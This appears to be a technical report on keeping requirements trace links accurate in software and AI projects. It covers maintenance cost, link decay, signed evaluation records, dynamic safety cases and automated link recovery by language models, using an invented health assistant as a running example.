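At ten minutes per check, the slow-changing project needs about 17 hours, roughly a fifth of one person's time. The fast-changing one needs 100 hours, more than one full-time job.

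A small edit can touch a large share of the links. If 600 of the 2,000 links lead to the system prompt, and the company versions the prompt as a single item, correcting a comma touches 30% of all links. Splitting the prompt into separately versioned instructions would reduce that share, but somebody would then have to judge whether a change to one instruction affects the others. The minutes spent on each link also vary, from almost none when software compares two version numbers to perhaps half an hour when a person has to reread a policy clause. Software that repairs links automatically would lower the average if people did not have to check every repair.

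In *Do developers benefit from requirements traceability*, links saved people about three and a half minutes per maintenance task, so a team would need to do some 280 such tasks a fortnight to recover the company's 17 hours of upkeep. This understates the benefit, because people with links also got more tasks right. Dividing the average time by the share of correct answers gives a saving of about 14 minutes per correct solution, which lowers the break-even point to about 70 correct solutions a fortnight. With 100 hours of upkeep, the team would need around 420.

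A small team will not solve 420 maintenance tasks in two weeks. If only developers' time counts, the sceptics are probably right that trace links take more time than they save on a small, fast-changing project where developers check every link by hand. The case for keeping the links must then rest on the harm they help to prevent, which varies enormously between requirements.

### Tracing only the riskiest requirements

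The usual reply to the sceptics is value-based tracing, in which a team keeps detailed, up-to-date links for the requirements where a mistake would do the most damage, and rough links or none for the rest. Many of Ramesh's high-end users already worked this way. One of them said that tracing was "feasible only for critical aspects of the project" if costs were to stay under control. NASA's lighter rule for Class D software follows a similar logic, as it still requires links to hazards.

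Tracing only the riskiest requirements can save a lot of time. If the riskiest fifth of the health assistant's requirements account for a fifth of its links, the fast-changing project has 400 links to maintain, and maintenance time falls from 100 hours a fortnight to 20. But risky requirements tend to have more tests and documents. If they account for half of the links, maintenance takes 50 hours a fortnight.

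To decide which links deserve a check, a team could compare the cost of checking with the loss it expects to avoid. Let c be the cost of a check, p the chance that the change has made the link wrong, q the chance that a wrong link leads to a failure that nothing else catches, and L the cost of that failure. The check is worthwhile if

p × q × L > c

If ten minutes of work costs $17, p is 2% and q is 10%, the check pays for itself when the failure would cost more than about $8,500. A chatbot telling someone with a heart attack to see a doctor next week would cost far more than that, while a badly formatted list would cost far less. Sceptics and advocates could agree on this formula and still disagree about most projects, because nobody has good figures for p and q.

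Value-based tracing is weak because somebody has to know in advance which requirements are risky. Suppose the health assistant has a requirement to keep replies under 120 words. It looks like a style rule, so the team doesn't trace it. Later an editor lowers the limit to 60 words, and the model starts to leave out the advice to call emergency services when a user lists several symptoms. A link between the length limit and the emergency requirement would have shown the editor the risk, but the team would have recorded that link only if it had already understood that the length limit affected safety.

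De la Vara and colleagues attribute the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 to poor management of changes in assumptions and operating conditions. The rocket reused software from Ariane 4, which relied on an assumption about the flight path that was safe for Ariane 4 but did not hold for Ariane 5. An engineer ranking Ariane 4's requirements by risk could reasonably have put that assumption near the bottom.

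A team can hedge by keeping rough links for everything, for example from each requirement to a whole document instead of a paragraph, and by ranking the requirements again whenever the product gets a new use. Rough links take little work to maintain because most edits don't break them, but they are less informative. In the survey by de la Vara and colleagues, 38% of respondents complained that in most or all of their projects, the links were too coarse to show accurately what a change would affect.

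## The case for recording or regenerating links by machine

Advocates and sceptics of tracing mostly assume that people enter and correct the links by hand. On a third view, tracing is costly and error-prone because of this manual work. Developers already leave records of their work when they save files, run tests and release versions. Software could turn those records into links, or work out the links from the items themselves when somebody asks for them.

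Researchers had taken up this goal by 2012, and in 2014 they restated it as the challenge of "ubiquitous traceability". Guo and colleagues describe it as tracing that takes no extra human effort, because software creates and updates the links from whatever evidence a project produces. In 2024 they still called it a vision, though one that large language models were making more plausible.

### Links recorded while people work

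ILCom is a research tool that links requirements to code using a log of the files developers open. It relies on a habit that many teams already have. When developers commit their work, meaning that they save a batch of changes, they write the number of the relevant ticket in the accompanying message. ILCom then works in four steps:

1. A plug-in in the code editor logs every file that the developer selects or edits.
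2. When the developer commits with a ticket number in the message, ILCom assigns everything in the log to that requirement and starts a new log.
3. It turns the log into links and discards doubtful ones, such as files that the developer opened only briefly.
4. It adds files that the linked code refers to.

If a message has no ticket number, the log keeps running until a later message has one, so work on one requirement can be recorded under another. An earlier version of the tool relied on developers to select a requirement before they started work. Students often didn't, apparently because even one extra click was too much when they got no benefit from it, and only 43% of the resulting links were correct.

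ILCom was tested on six students who spent about five months building a navigation app for university buildings, with an outside company as the customer. Afterwards the students judged every pairing of 17 requirements with 66 files and identified 309 true links.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| ILCom | 90.0% | 79.0% |
| Ticket numbers in commit messages only | 67.5% | 44.3% |
| Similarity of the texts | 36.9% | 55.7% |

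ILCom therefore found about 244 of the 309 links and added about 27 wrong ones. Those figures probably overstate ILCom's accuracy, because the researchers tried several filter settings on this project and reported the best combination. Without steps 3 and 4, precision was 84.9% and recall 67.3%. True links also made up 28% of all pairs, compared with the 1–5% that is common elsewhere, so random guessing would have had a precision of 28%. Only 56% of the students' commits contained a ticket number, although the project's guidelines required one.

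A precision of 90% is good enough for a developer looking for the right file, but it is more of a problem for an auditor. If ILCom created 2,000 links at that precision, about 200 would be wrong, and nobody would know which. Checking all 2,000 at two minutes each would take about 67 hours. ILCom also can't yet repair its links when the code changes.

Suppose the company behind the invented health assistant used ILCom and kept its system prompt as a file in the code repository. A developer who writes the emergency instruction under the ticket for the emergency requirement gets a correct link with no extra work. Later, an editor working on a ticket called "friendlier tone" softens the instruction. ILCom adds a link from the tone requirement to the prompt file and keeps the old link from the emergency requirement. A careful colleague could notice that the two requirements now share a file, but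 if the whole prompt is a single file, dozens of requirements share it, and the colleague can learn very little from the link.

### Requirements as parts of the program

*ReqToCode* would stop a program from building until somebody fixes some kinds of broken links. A tool reads the requirements from the company's database and generates a small piece of code for each one, containing its title and status. Developers refer to this generated code wherever they implement or test the requirement. If the company withdraws the requirement, the tool first marks the generated code as deprecated, and developers see a warning wherever they still refer to it. After a grace period, the tool deletes the generated code, and the build fails until somebody deals with the remaining references.

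The build catches references to requirements that no longer exist, including misspelled ones. A separate report lists requirements that no code refers to and those that no test refers to. Neither check catches code that refers to a requirement without meeting it. If a developer implements a requirement but forgets the reference, the tool has no record of the work.

Rewording a requirement doesn't break the build, because the identifier stays the same. *ReqToCode* proposes comparing the dates when the requirement and its code last changed. In its example, someone changes a requirement on 18 February so that the software must check a sensor reading's unit as well as its range. The code was last changed on 29 January, so the tool reports possible drift.

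This signal is easy to lose. If a developer fixes a typo in that code on 19 February, the code is newer than the requirement again, and the warning about the unit disappears. The paper also aims to report code that is newer than its requirement, but people usually write code after the requirement, so simply comparing dates would flag almost every link in a project. Recording when somebody last reviewed each link would solve both problems, but it would bring back some of the manual work that the method is meant to remove.

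Ariadne, a working tool that supports Java, C and C++, applies the method to its own development. The paper reports on no other project and gives no error rates or figures for time saved.

Suppose a Java program assembles the health assistant's system prompt, with a reference to the relevant requirement beside each instruction. If somebody withdraws the emergency requirement by mistake, the developers get a warning. If somebody deletes the evaluation with the 200 emergency messages, the report shows a requirement without a test. If the team extends the requirement to cover overdoses, the dates flag the instruction for review. But if the editor softens the instruction, the program builds as usual, because the reference beside it hasn't changed. If staff edit the prompt through a web form, the compiler never processes it.

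### Links worked out when somebody needs them

A company could also have software find links on request instead of storing them. Guo and colleagues call these "just-in-time" links. An engineer picks one item, such as the emergency requirement, and the software compares it with every evaluation and returns the likely matches.

Older tools compare words. A common formula gives each word in a document the weight

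tf × log₂(n / df)

where tf is how often the word occurs in that document, n is the number of documents, and df is the number of documents that contain the word. If "emergency" occurs in two of the health assistant's eight evaluations, the second factor is log₂(8/2) = 2. If "user" occurs in all eight, the factor is log₂(8/8) = 0, and the word counts for nothing. Two documents get a high similarity score if they share words with large weights. An evaluation about overdoses that never uses the word "emergency" would score badly.

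Newer tools use a language model to judge whether two items belong together. In an example from Guo and colleagues, Anthropic's model Claude compared a requirement to put errors in a queue with a description of how the software reports errors, found a link and explained why. A language model handles differences in wording much better, but Guo and colleagues warned in 2024 that discussing hundreds of links this way takes too much time and money.

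A link that software finds today is up to date, but it may well be wrong, since the accuracy of these tools varies widely. Some links can't be recovered from the texts. For example, comparing a particular score with the approval of model 3.1 won't show whether the safety committee relied on that score at its meeting. An auditor may also need to know which links the company was relying on in March. Regenerating the links in June with a newer model may produce a different set, so the company has to keep the March set anyway.

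### Proving which version somebody tested

Machines are best at handling links that depend on exact versions, such as the link from an evaluation to its result. A name like "model 3.1" is a poor basis for such a link. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that the weights, system prompts, filters and software behind a hosted model's public name can all change while the name stays the same.

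A hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file's contents, is more reliable. Changing a single comma in the file produces a different hash. Whoever runs a test can sign the score together with the hashes of the model, the prompt and the test files. Anyone can then check that nobody has altered the record since.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a system that does this even if the developer and the auditor don't trust each other. The test runs inside an enclave, a sealed part of a computer that protects its contents even from whoever operates the machine. The enclave first proves which software it is running. The developer then sends it the encrypted model and the auditor sends the encrypted test, and neither sees the other's files. After the run, the enclave publishes a signed record in a log, tying the score to the fingerprints of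 the model, the test code and the test data. If a user later talks to the model through another enclave, that enclave first checks that the model's fingerprint matches the log.

The prototype ran three standard benchmarks, with 500 prompts each, on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. With the enclave, 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 they cost on a graphics processor (GPU), the usual hardware for language models. The paper reports a ratio of 21.7, but its price table shows that this figure compares ordinary processors with a GPU before adding the enclave.

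The total cost can still be low. If each of the health assistant's 200 test messages takes 300 tokens, including the reply, the run costs about $3.50 and takes nine hours, compared with five minutes on the GPU.

Memory is the more serious limit, because the researchers had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave. The compressed copy scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the GPU, though other differences in the set-up explain part of the gap. Under their protocol, a developer can prove that the copy came from the full model, have the copy audited, and then deploy the full model. Every fingerprint would be genuine, but nobody would have audited the model that users talk to. Schnabl and colleagues expect enclaves with GPUs to run larger models and to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times.

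Signed records can also cover a model's whole history. In *Atlas*, Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) describe a design that requires a signed record for every step from data preparation to deployment, so a verifier can detect missing or out-of-order steps. They tried a prototype on the fine-tuning, or additional training, of two existing language models.

Ordinary practice is some way behind. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that the evaluation services of Amazon, OpenAI and Google do not sign their results. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) offers a common format for testing AI agents, but its reports are plain files that anyone handling them could edit, and signatures are only planned. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) produced a signed record, but used a placeholder for the model's fingerprint instead of calculating one from a real model file.

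Exact fingerprints make old evidence look obsolete after every edit, however small. *R-BED* (2026) proposes a register that stores, for each test result, which model, prompts, tools and data it depends on and how heavily. When one of these changes, the response might be a note in the register, a review by a person or a new test, depending on the size of the change. The company would then not have to repeat its evaluations after a trivial edit. Somebody still has to judge the size of the change, because replacing a few words can alter the meaning substantially, as when "call emergency services" becomes "seek medical advice".

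None of these records can show that a test suits the requirement. If the health assistant's 200 messages leave out overdoses, which the policy clause covers, the signature is still valid and the fingerprints still match. An auditor would have to read the messages to find the gap.

### Safety cases that change with the system

If software can identify which evidence a change affects, it could also help keep the safety case up to date. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2023), in *Leveraging Traceability to Integrate Safety Analysis Artifacts into the Software Development Process*, attribute much of the difficulty of keeping it current to hazard analysis and product development being separate processes.

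An earlier tool called SAFA uses trace links to bridge this gap. *Leveraging Artifact Trees to Evolve and Reuse Safety Cases* (Agrawal, Khoshmanesh and colleagues, 2019) describes how it compares a new version of a system with an approved one. For each version, the tool follows the links to build "artifact trees", which show how requirements, design, code and tests address a hazard. It then displays the differences in a "Delta Tree" and recommends updates to the safety case. The researchers tried SAFA on Dronology, a system for coordinating small drones, and a user study found that it helped people spot changes that might affect safety.

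Of the methods here, SAFA most directly shows what to recheck after a change, and people other than its developers have used it. But its trees contain only what the links lead to, so, like Kokaly's method, it can miss a new feature that nobody has linked to a hazard.

For AI systems, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, propose a "continuous-evolution pattern". This is a reusable outline for arguing that a system is still acceptably safe after an update. The developer has to show three things:

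- The update went through a formal change procedure, which includes a way to undo it.
- The new version shows no statistically significant decline on safety benchmarks compared with the previous version or another system.
- Running measurements of safety stay within limits that the developer set in advance.

The developer also keeps a record of who approved the revised safety case, and the evidence needs timestamps and automatic links to earlier versions.

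The condition about statistical significance can miss a decline that builds up over several updates. Suppose model 3.1 failed on 2 of the 200 emergency messages and model 3.2 fails on 6. The failure rate has tripled, but with so few failures the difference is not statistically significant. The next two updates add four failures each, and those increases aren't significant either. The assistant now fails on 7% of the messages instead of 1%, though every update passed its comparison with the previous version. A fixed limit on failures would have stopped this, so the checks have to rely mainly on limits set in advance.

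Lee and colleagues describe this pattern but do not apply it. Their case study, on a system that helps a government evaluate tenders, uses a different pattern, which compares an AI system with the human process it partly replaces.

The pattern builds on the dynamic safety cases of Cârlan and colleagues. As Lee and colleagues summarise it, each claim in the safety case is linked to live measurements of the system, and partly automated software manages revisions as the system changes. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated the approach on a template for a safety case about a model's cyber capabilities.

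The health assistant's company could measure how often the assistant mentions emergency services in conversations about emergencies. If the softened instruction changed the assistant's behaviour, this figure would fall soon after version 13 of the prompt went live, even if all the company's trace links were wrong. But software would have to identify those conversations, and it might miss the same unusual cases that the assistant gets wrong.

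## How often trace links are missing or out of date

A trace link may be missing, wrong from the start, or decayed, meaning that a change to a linked item made it wrong. Someone has to search for missing links. A second person needs to check new links for mistakes, because later edits may never draw attention to them. To catch decay, someone has to check a link again whenever an item at either end changes. An auditor who finds a wrong link can't tell whether it was wrong from the start or decayed unless the company has kept the old versions of both items.

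A project's trace links can also become incomplete without any existing link breaking. A set of links that was complete in March is incomplete in April if the team has added ten requirements and linked none of them. *Enhancing Automated Software Traceability by Transfer Learning from Open-World Data* (2022) distinguishes revising existing links from adding links for new items.

### Seven safety-critical projects

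In *Mind the Gap*, Rempel, Mäder and colleagues (2014) compared the links in seven safety-critical software projects with those the relevant guidelines require, and found that none of the projects fully conformed. They modelled the items each guideline expects, such as hazards, requirements and tests, and the links it requires between them, then listed where each project's data differed from the model.

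They looked for problems including missing paths, redundant links and inconsistent data. If a guideline requires a path from each hazard through a safety requirement to a test, a project that links its tests only to design documents, and those documents to nothing else, is missing that path. If a project links a requirement to the code both directly and through a design document, one route is redundant, and after a few edits the two may lead to different code.

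A single missing path is enough for a project to fail, so the finding that none of the seven conformed fully may sound worse than it is. It shows that complete tracing is rare, but not whether a typical project lacks 2% of its links or half of them. The sample is also small. Even if the researchers had picked the projects at random, a result of none in seven would be compatible with full conformance in up to about a third of all projects. The method also checks only which links exist, so a project could pass with links that are wrong.

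In *Strategic Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects* (2013), Mäder, Jones and colleagues examined the trace information in ten submissions that manufacturers had prepared for the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medical devices. They found nine widespread problems that made it harder for the regulator to assess the products' safety promptly. Manufacturers had good reason to tidy up these documents before sending them, so their everyday trace links were probably no better.

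### A study that failed for lack of links

*When Traceability Goes Awry* (Fucci, Alégroth and Axelsson, 2022) describes a research project that failed because trace links that everyone had assumed existed did not. The partner was a large, unnamed telecommunications company. Its testing department suspected that it was putting more effort into quality than users could see in the products. The researchers called this "quality inflation" and set out to find where it occurred.

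They planned to identify the requirements that caused the most trouble and see whether those requirements also had poor tests. This needed a link from each requirement to its tests, and the company had none. So the researchers tried a detour:

1. Go from the requirement to the issue reports about it, which the company did link.
2. Go from each issue report to the commit that fixed the problem.
3. Go from the commit to the tests that belong with the changed code.

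The second step failed because only about 10% of issue reports named a commit, so the rest could not be traced further even if every other link were perfect. The researchers then searched commit messages from 2016 to mid-2020 for issue numbers, since the company's message template has a field for them, but found few matches. When they read 50 random messages, they found that automatic tools had filled in most of the templates, or that developers had used the field for tidying up code.

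The managers knew that requirements and issue reports were linked, but they hadn't considered the missing links to the code, which lay outside their work. The researchers learned of the missing links from people in more operational roles and advise others to involve such staff early.

The company had never enforced links between these requirements and tests, so the case is mainly about links that nobody made. Fucci and colleagues suspect that existing links going out of date also contributed. In their scenario, one team changes a core component and the components around it without knowing which documents another team keeps about them, and the links become slightly more outdated with each change. They did not investigate whether this had happened.

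The company has thousands of developers and millions of lines of code, and the researchers report that it delivers on time and keeps its customers satisfied. They conclude that the academic literature may have overstated the need for traceability. But the company's products include charging systems and mobile financial services, where a fault is more likely to lose money than to kill people. The study also began because the company's testers doubted that their work was producing the quality it should, and without trace links nobody could check whether they were right.

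Open-source projects are also missing links between commits and issues. *Traceability in the Wild* (2018) examined six projects and found that developers had linked only 60% of commits, on average, to an issue. That is much better than the 10% figure, but the 10% is the share of issue reports that name a commit, not the share of commits that name an issue.

### How code changes break links

A link to code usually stores the name of a file, a class or a method. For example, a link might connect the requirement about safe doses to DoseChecker, a class in the health assistant's program that compares a dose with the safe maximum. Developers often refactor code, which means reorganising it without changing what it does, and the stored name may then be useless or misleading.

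| Change | What goes wrong | Does the old link still lead to code? |
|---|---|---|
| Rename: DoseChecker becomes DosageService | The link holds a name that no longer exists | No |
| Delete: a developer removes DoseChecker | Perhaps no code meets the requirement any more | No |
| Merge: a larger class, MedicineService, absorbs DoseChecker | The link needs a new target, which also does many other things | No |
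| Split: a new class takes over children's doses | The link covers only part of the code that meets the requirement | Yes |
| Move: the comparison goes to another class, and DoseChecker only formats the answer | The link leads to code that no longer does what the requirement says | Yes |

Software can find the first three by looking up the name, and anyone who opens the link will notice them too. After a split or a move, the link still works, so a count of dead links would miss it. The same is true if a developer leaves DoseChecker where it is but raises the maximum dose by mistake. A count of dead links is therefore a minimum estimate of decay, and the links it misses are the most likely to mislead an auditor.

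### Three ways to repair links

Mäder and Gotel's traceMaintainer updates trace links by recording engineers' edits to design diagrams and detecting sequences that form one recognisable change. For example, if an engineer deletes a property of a class, creates a new class with the property's name and connects the two classes, the tool can recognise that the property has become a class of its own. A rule then moves the property's links to the new class. The tool has to record the edits as they happen and needs a rule for each kind of change. *ReqToCode* describes the approach as partly automated and still dependent on continuous monitoring and human checks.

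Rahimi and Cleland-Huang's Trace Link Evolver compares versions after developers have made their changes, so nobody has to monitor the developers. As they explain in *Grand Challenges of Traceability*, it starts with one version of the requirements and code and a set of links between them. It then checks the next version for predefined kinds of change by comparing the texts and using tools that detect refactoring. Each kind of change has its own rules for adding or deleting links.

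The researchers tested the tool in three settings. In a controlled experiment, eleven developers modified two Java applications. The researchers then tried several variants of the tool on six releases of Dronology, the drone system, including one that used a person's feedback to correct the links along the way. They also ran the tool across 27 releases of Cassandra, a large open-source database. The tool's links were significantly more accurate than links based only on similar wording.

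Rahimi's dissertation, *Leveraging Change Patterns and Software Traceability* (2017), makes the same comparison with methods that rebuild the links from scratch after a change. The comparison is sensible for a team deciding between two tools, but it doesn't show how quickly links go out of date. Measuring that would require the accuracy of links that nobody updated. Neither summary gives that figure or the tool's own precision and recall.

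The omission matters because rebuilding links from word similarity can be a weak baseline. In the student project used to test ILCom, text similarity had a precision of only 37%. Suppose 95% of a project's old links are still right after a release. A repair tool whose links are 90% right would easily outdo such a rebuild, yet leave the project with a larger share of wrong links than if it had kept the old ones. Keeping only the old links, however, would leave new code with none. A fair comparison would have to report wrong links and missing links separately.

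TRAIL, described in *Automatic Traceability Maintenance via Machine Learning Classification* (Mills, Escobar-Avila and Haiduc, 2018), learns from a project's existing links. It takes 131 measurements of each pair of items, such as how much vocabulary they share and how high one ranks when the other is used as a search query. Using pairs that people have already judged, a classifier learns which combinations of measurements suggest a true link. It can then classify new pairs, or reclassify old ones after a change. Unlike traceMaintainer and Trace Link Evolver, TRAIL needs no hand-written rules about kinds of change.

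On 11 datasets from six software systems, TRAIL's precision averaged about 75% and its recall about 76%. Results varied widely between datasets. On one, it found 99% of the true links with 96% precision, and on another it found 56% with 59% precision. It beat the best of seven text-search methods on every dataset.

These datasets are snapshots, however, so no item changed between training and testing. The researchers repeatedly hid a tenth of the pairs, trained the classifier on the rest and tested it on the hidden ones. Because they hid pairs rather than whole items, the training data usually included other pairs involving the same requirement or the same class. A new requirement would have no such pairs. The test therefore shows that TRAIL can fill gaps in a partly completed trace matrix, but it provides little evidence of how well TRAIL detects links that have gone out of date.

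TRAIL could do real damage if a team let it delete links. Suppose a project has 1,000 links, of which 950 are still right, and TRAIL recognises 76% of true links, as it did in the tests. It would reject 228 good links in order to catch at most 50 bad ones. It might not catch many of the bad ones, because an outdated link often joins two items that still share most of their words. Guo and colleagues argue that any practical maintenance tool must be able to handle a mixture of machine-made and handmade links and leave the handmade ones untouched. That would protect the 228 good links but also leave the 50 bad ones in place. It would be better to use such a tool to prioritise links for a person to check.

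traceMaintainer suits a team that does its design work in one modelling program and can write rules for the changes it makes most often. TRAIL suits a team with many old links that it trusts. If those links have already decayed, though, the classifier learns from the mistakes.

### How decay adds up along a chain

The health assistant's trace chain has five links, and an auditor needs all of them. Assume that each link has a 95% chance of surviving a release, that breaks are independent of one another and that nobody repairs anything. Nobody has measured the 95%, which serves only to show how the sum works. If s is the chance that one link survives one release, k the number of links and n the number of releases, then

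chance that the whole chain survives = s^(k × n)

If each link has a 95% chance of staying up to date through a release, independently of the others, the chance that five links are all still up to date is 0.95^5, or 77%, after one release and 0.95^20, or 36%, after four. A company that releases every fortnight makes 26 releases a year.

| Assumed survival per link and release | After 1 release | After 4 releases | After 26 releases |
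|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.1% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 27% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 88% |

Small differences in the assumed rate greatly affect how often requirements need checking. A yearly check might be enough for many requirements at 99.9%, but at 95% nearly every chain would be broken long before the check.

Independence is a poor assumption, because neighbouring links share an item. If an editor rewrites the emergency instruction, the links into and out of it may break together. When breaks coincide, the same number of broken links affects fewer chains. With 95% survival per link, the chance that a five-link chain survives one release could be anywhere from 75%, if no two links ever break together, to 95%, if all five always break together. The 77% figure, which assumes independence, is near the low end of that range.

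Some links are also more fragile than others. If three quarters of the chains never break, and each link in the remaining quarter has only an 80% chance of surviving a release, the average over all links is still 95% for the first release. But after four releases about 75% of the chains are intact instead of 36%, and all the broken ones are in the fragile quarter. Knowing which quarter to check would help this company much more than knowing the average decay rate.

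The five links in the health assistant's chain don't all go out of date in the same way either. The link from the evaluation to its result records a past event. If the score came from that evaluation on model 3.1, the link will always be correct, but once the company releases model 3.2, the result no longer describes the model that users talk to.

Teams do repair broken links. If the health assistant's company found and fixed 80% of them after each release, the effective survival rate would rise from 95% to 99%, and the chain's chance of being intact after four releases would rise to 82%. Repairs this prompt may be unusual. At the workshop behind *Grand Challenges of Traceability*, participants wrote down how and when links get updated. Their answers included "rarely", when a commit occurs, under external pressure and "before certification by an unlucky guy". These are researchers' impressions,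 not data. But if teams commonly update links just before certification, auditors see them at their most accurate, and anyone who relies on them a few months later will find more of them out of date.

### Measuring the rate

Papers on traceability often say that links decay. *R2Code* (2026), citing earlier work, describes links in changing code as "frequently missing, outdated, or inconsistent". Very few studies follow the same links through several releases. The conformance study and the medical-device review each looked at projects at one point in time, and Fucci and colleagues searched more than four years of commits but found that most of the links they were looking for were missing. *Enhancing Automated Software Traceability by Transfer Learning from Open-World Data* tests whether software can link new items but leaves revising old links out of scope.

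Cassandra's 27 releases come closest to showing how quickly trace links go out of date. But judging by its title, the published dataset that Rahimi and Cleland-Huang (2016) describe in *Artifact* has trace matrices for only the starting and ending versions. Comparing the two would show how many of the original links no longer hold. If half no longer held, an average of about 97.4% would have survived each of the 26 updates. The same result could come from slow, steady decay or from one large reorganisation that broke half the links in a week, and a team would need to prepare for these very differently.

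To establish how often trace links go out of date, researchers would take a random sample of links that were correct in one release and have people recheck each one in every later release, without repairing any. They would record which change broke each link and report results separately for links to code, tests and documents. The rate for Java classes may not apply to prompts and policies, so those would need their own samples.

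Such a study would need to check about 1,800 links per release to measure a 5% loss to within one percentage point, and more if one reorganisation tends to break many links at once. If two people each spent ten minutes judging every link, this would take 600 hours of work per release. A margin of two points would need about 460 links and 150 hours.

The judges also have to agree on what a correct link is. In *Gray Links in the Use of Requirements Traceability*, Niu, Wang and Gupta (2016) had three groups trace the same requirement, one to verify the code, one to change it, and one to reuse it in another application. By the participants' votes, around 20% of the links were correct for only one of the three tasks. A study of how links decay would therefore have to fix the purpose in advance, which for a safety requirement would presumably be verification.

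Even with a fixed purpose, careless judging could badly distort the result. If 5% of links break in a release, and the judges misjudge 5% of good links and 5% of bad ones, they would report a loss of 9.5%, almost twice the true figure. The researchers could estimate this error by slipping in pairs of items that had not changed since the last check and counting how often the judges called those links broken.

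## How accurate automated link recovery is

A company that doesn't want to pay people to record trace links can have software find them when it needs them. The software can miss a real link or report a wrong one, and which mistake is worse depends on how the company uses the links. Suppose the team behind the invented health assistant uses recovered links to decide what to retest after a change. A missed link may mean that nobody reruns an important test, while a wrong link wastes a few minutes. If the team uses the links to show coverage, a missed link makes a tested requirement look untested, which somebody will probably notice and correct, but a wrong link can make an untested requirement look tested. The F2 score gives recall more weight than precision, so it suits decisions about retesting much better than claims about coverage.

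### Matching words

The oldest tools turn two documents' lists of word weights into one similarity score:

similarity = (sum of the products of matching weights) / (length of list A × length of list B)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The result is 1 if two documents use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they share none. In this invented example, the tool compares the emergency requirement with two evaluations:

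| Word | Weight in requirement | Weight in heart-attack evaluation | Weight in overdose evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| emergency | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| call | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| chest | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| overdose | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The heart-attack evaluation scores (4 × 6 + 1 × 1) / (√17 × √73) = 0.71, and the overdose evaluation scores 1 / (√17 × √37) = 0.04. With a threshold of 0.3, the tool proposes the first link and misses the second, even though an overdose is also an emergency.

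In *How Requirements Quality Makes (or Breaks) Traceability Link Recovery*, Hey and Frattini (2026) ran several older methods on two public Java projects, eTour (tourism) and iTrust (medical records). The requirements in both are use cases, which describe step by step how someone uses the system.

| Older method | eTour precision | eTour recall | iTrust precision | iTrust recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
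| Word matching | 55.7% | 42.7% | 20.8% | 22.7% |
| Word matching that allows for words that tend to occur together | 45.2% | 45.3% | 25.1% | 25.5% |
| Comparing single sentences with single pieces of code by meaning | 50.5% | 59.7% | 23.4% | 24.1% |

These are best-case figures, because the researchers used the answer key to choose the threshold for each project. A team without an answer key would have to guess the threshold.

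Other methods train a model on links that people have confirmed, but most projects have too few of them. *Synergistic Enhancement of Requirement-to-Code Traceability* describes a way to generate more examples from a small set. For each known link, a language model writes new code for the requirement and a new requirement for the code, which triples the number of examples. This and a better text encoder raised F2 scores by up to 28.9% over an established method. A project still needs some correct links to start with.

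### Retrieval followed by a yes-or-no question

By 2025 the leading method for projects with no known links was to have software shortlist likely files and a language model judge them. A tool called LiSSA works like this:

1. An embedding model turns every requirement and code file into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that texts can match even if they use different words.
2. For each requirement, the tool retrieves the 20 files with the most similar lists.
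3. A language model reads the requirement with one of these files at a time and answers whether they are linked.
4. Each "yes" becomes a candidate link.

Banerjee and colleagues rebuilt LiSSA with OpenAI's GPT-5 and tested it on eTour, iTrust and Dronology, the drone system. The language model reads only the 20 files that the tool retrieves. Retrieval found 248 of eTour's 308 true links, 152 of iTrust's 286 and 176 of Dronology's 393, an average of 59.5% across the three systems. A better language model could not raise average recall above that figure.

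Some of the loss comes from limiting the shortlist to 20 files per requirement. The answer key links one Dronology requirement, that waypoints need a longitude, latitude and altitude, to 76 files. Even a perfect ranking would lose 56 of those links, or 14% of all the true links in the project. A longer shortlist could include more true links, but the language model would have to judge more pairs.

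Asking a yes-or-no question misses more links. With GPT-5, average precision was 43.6% and average recall was 42.3%. The original LiSSA, which used the older GPT-4o, had a precision of 27.8% and a recall of 51.0%. The newer model answered "yes" less often, but more of its "yes" answers were correct. A company that upgrades the model inside its tracing tool could lose correct links even if the requirements and code haven't changed.

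### Reading the whole code base

Recent language models can read a small project's entire code at once, so retrieval is no longer necessary for projects of that size. In the single-agent method that Banerjee and colleagues tested, GPT-5 receives one requirement at a time, along with all the code, and lists every file it identifies as linked to that requirement. The model can take into account how files work together, which it can't do when it reads each file separately.

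The researchers also tried two ways of having the model check its own work. In self-correction, one copy of the model proposes links, another looks for mistakes, and a third revises the list. In debate, one copy argues for links and another against them, each responds to the other's list, and a third copy decides.

They used two prompts. The cautious one simply asks for links, while the recall-seeking one tells the model to prefer wrong links to missed ones. All figures here are averages over the three projects:

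| Method | Prompt | Precision | Recall | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Cautious | 43.6% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Retrieval | Recall-seeking | 30.2% | 55.1% | 46.6% |
| Single agent | Cautious | 43.5% | 50.4% | 46.8% |
| Single agent | Recall-seeking | 17.8% | 80.9% | 46.3% |
| Self-correction | Recall-seeking | 26.9% | 66.5% | 49.4% |
| Debate | Cautious | 35.8% | 60.2% | 50.8% |
| Debate | Recall-seeking | 24.5% | 71.0% | 49.5% |

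A single agent that reads the whole code base has higher recall than retrieval, by 8.1 percentage points when both use the cautious prompt and by 25.8 points when both use the recall-seeking one. The paper's main result is a larger gain of 38.6 points, from 42.3% to 80.9%, because it compares retrieval using the cautious prompt with the agent using the recall-seeking prompt. Much of that gain comes from the one extra sentence in the recall-seeking prompt.

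These differences barely show in the F2 scores. The single agent scores about the same with either prompt, although it finds half of the true links with one and four fifths with the other. A safety team should look at precision and recall separately and decide which mistakes it can tolerate.

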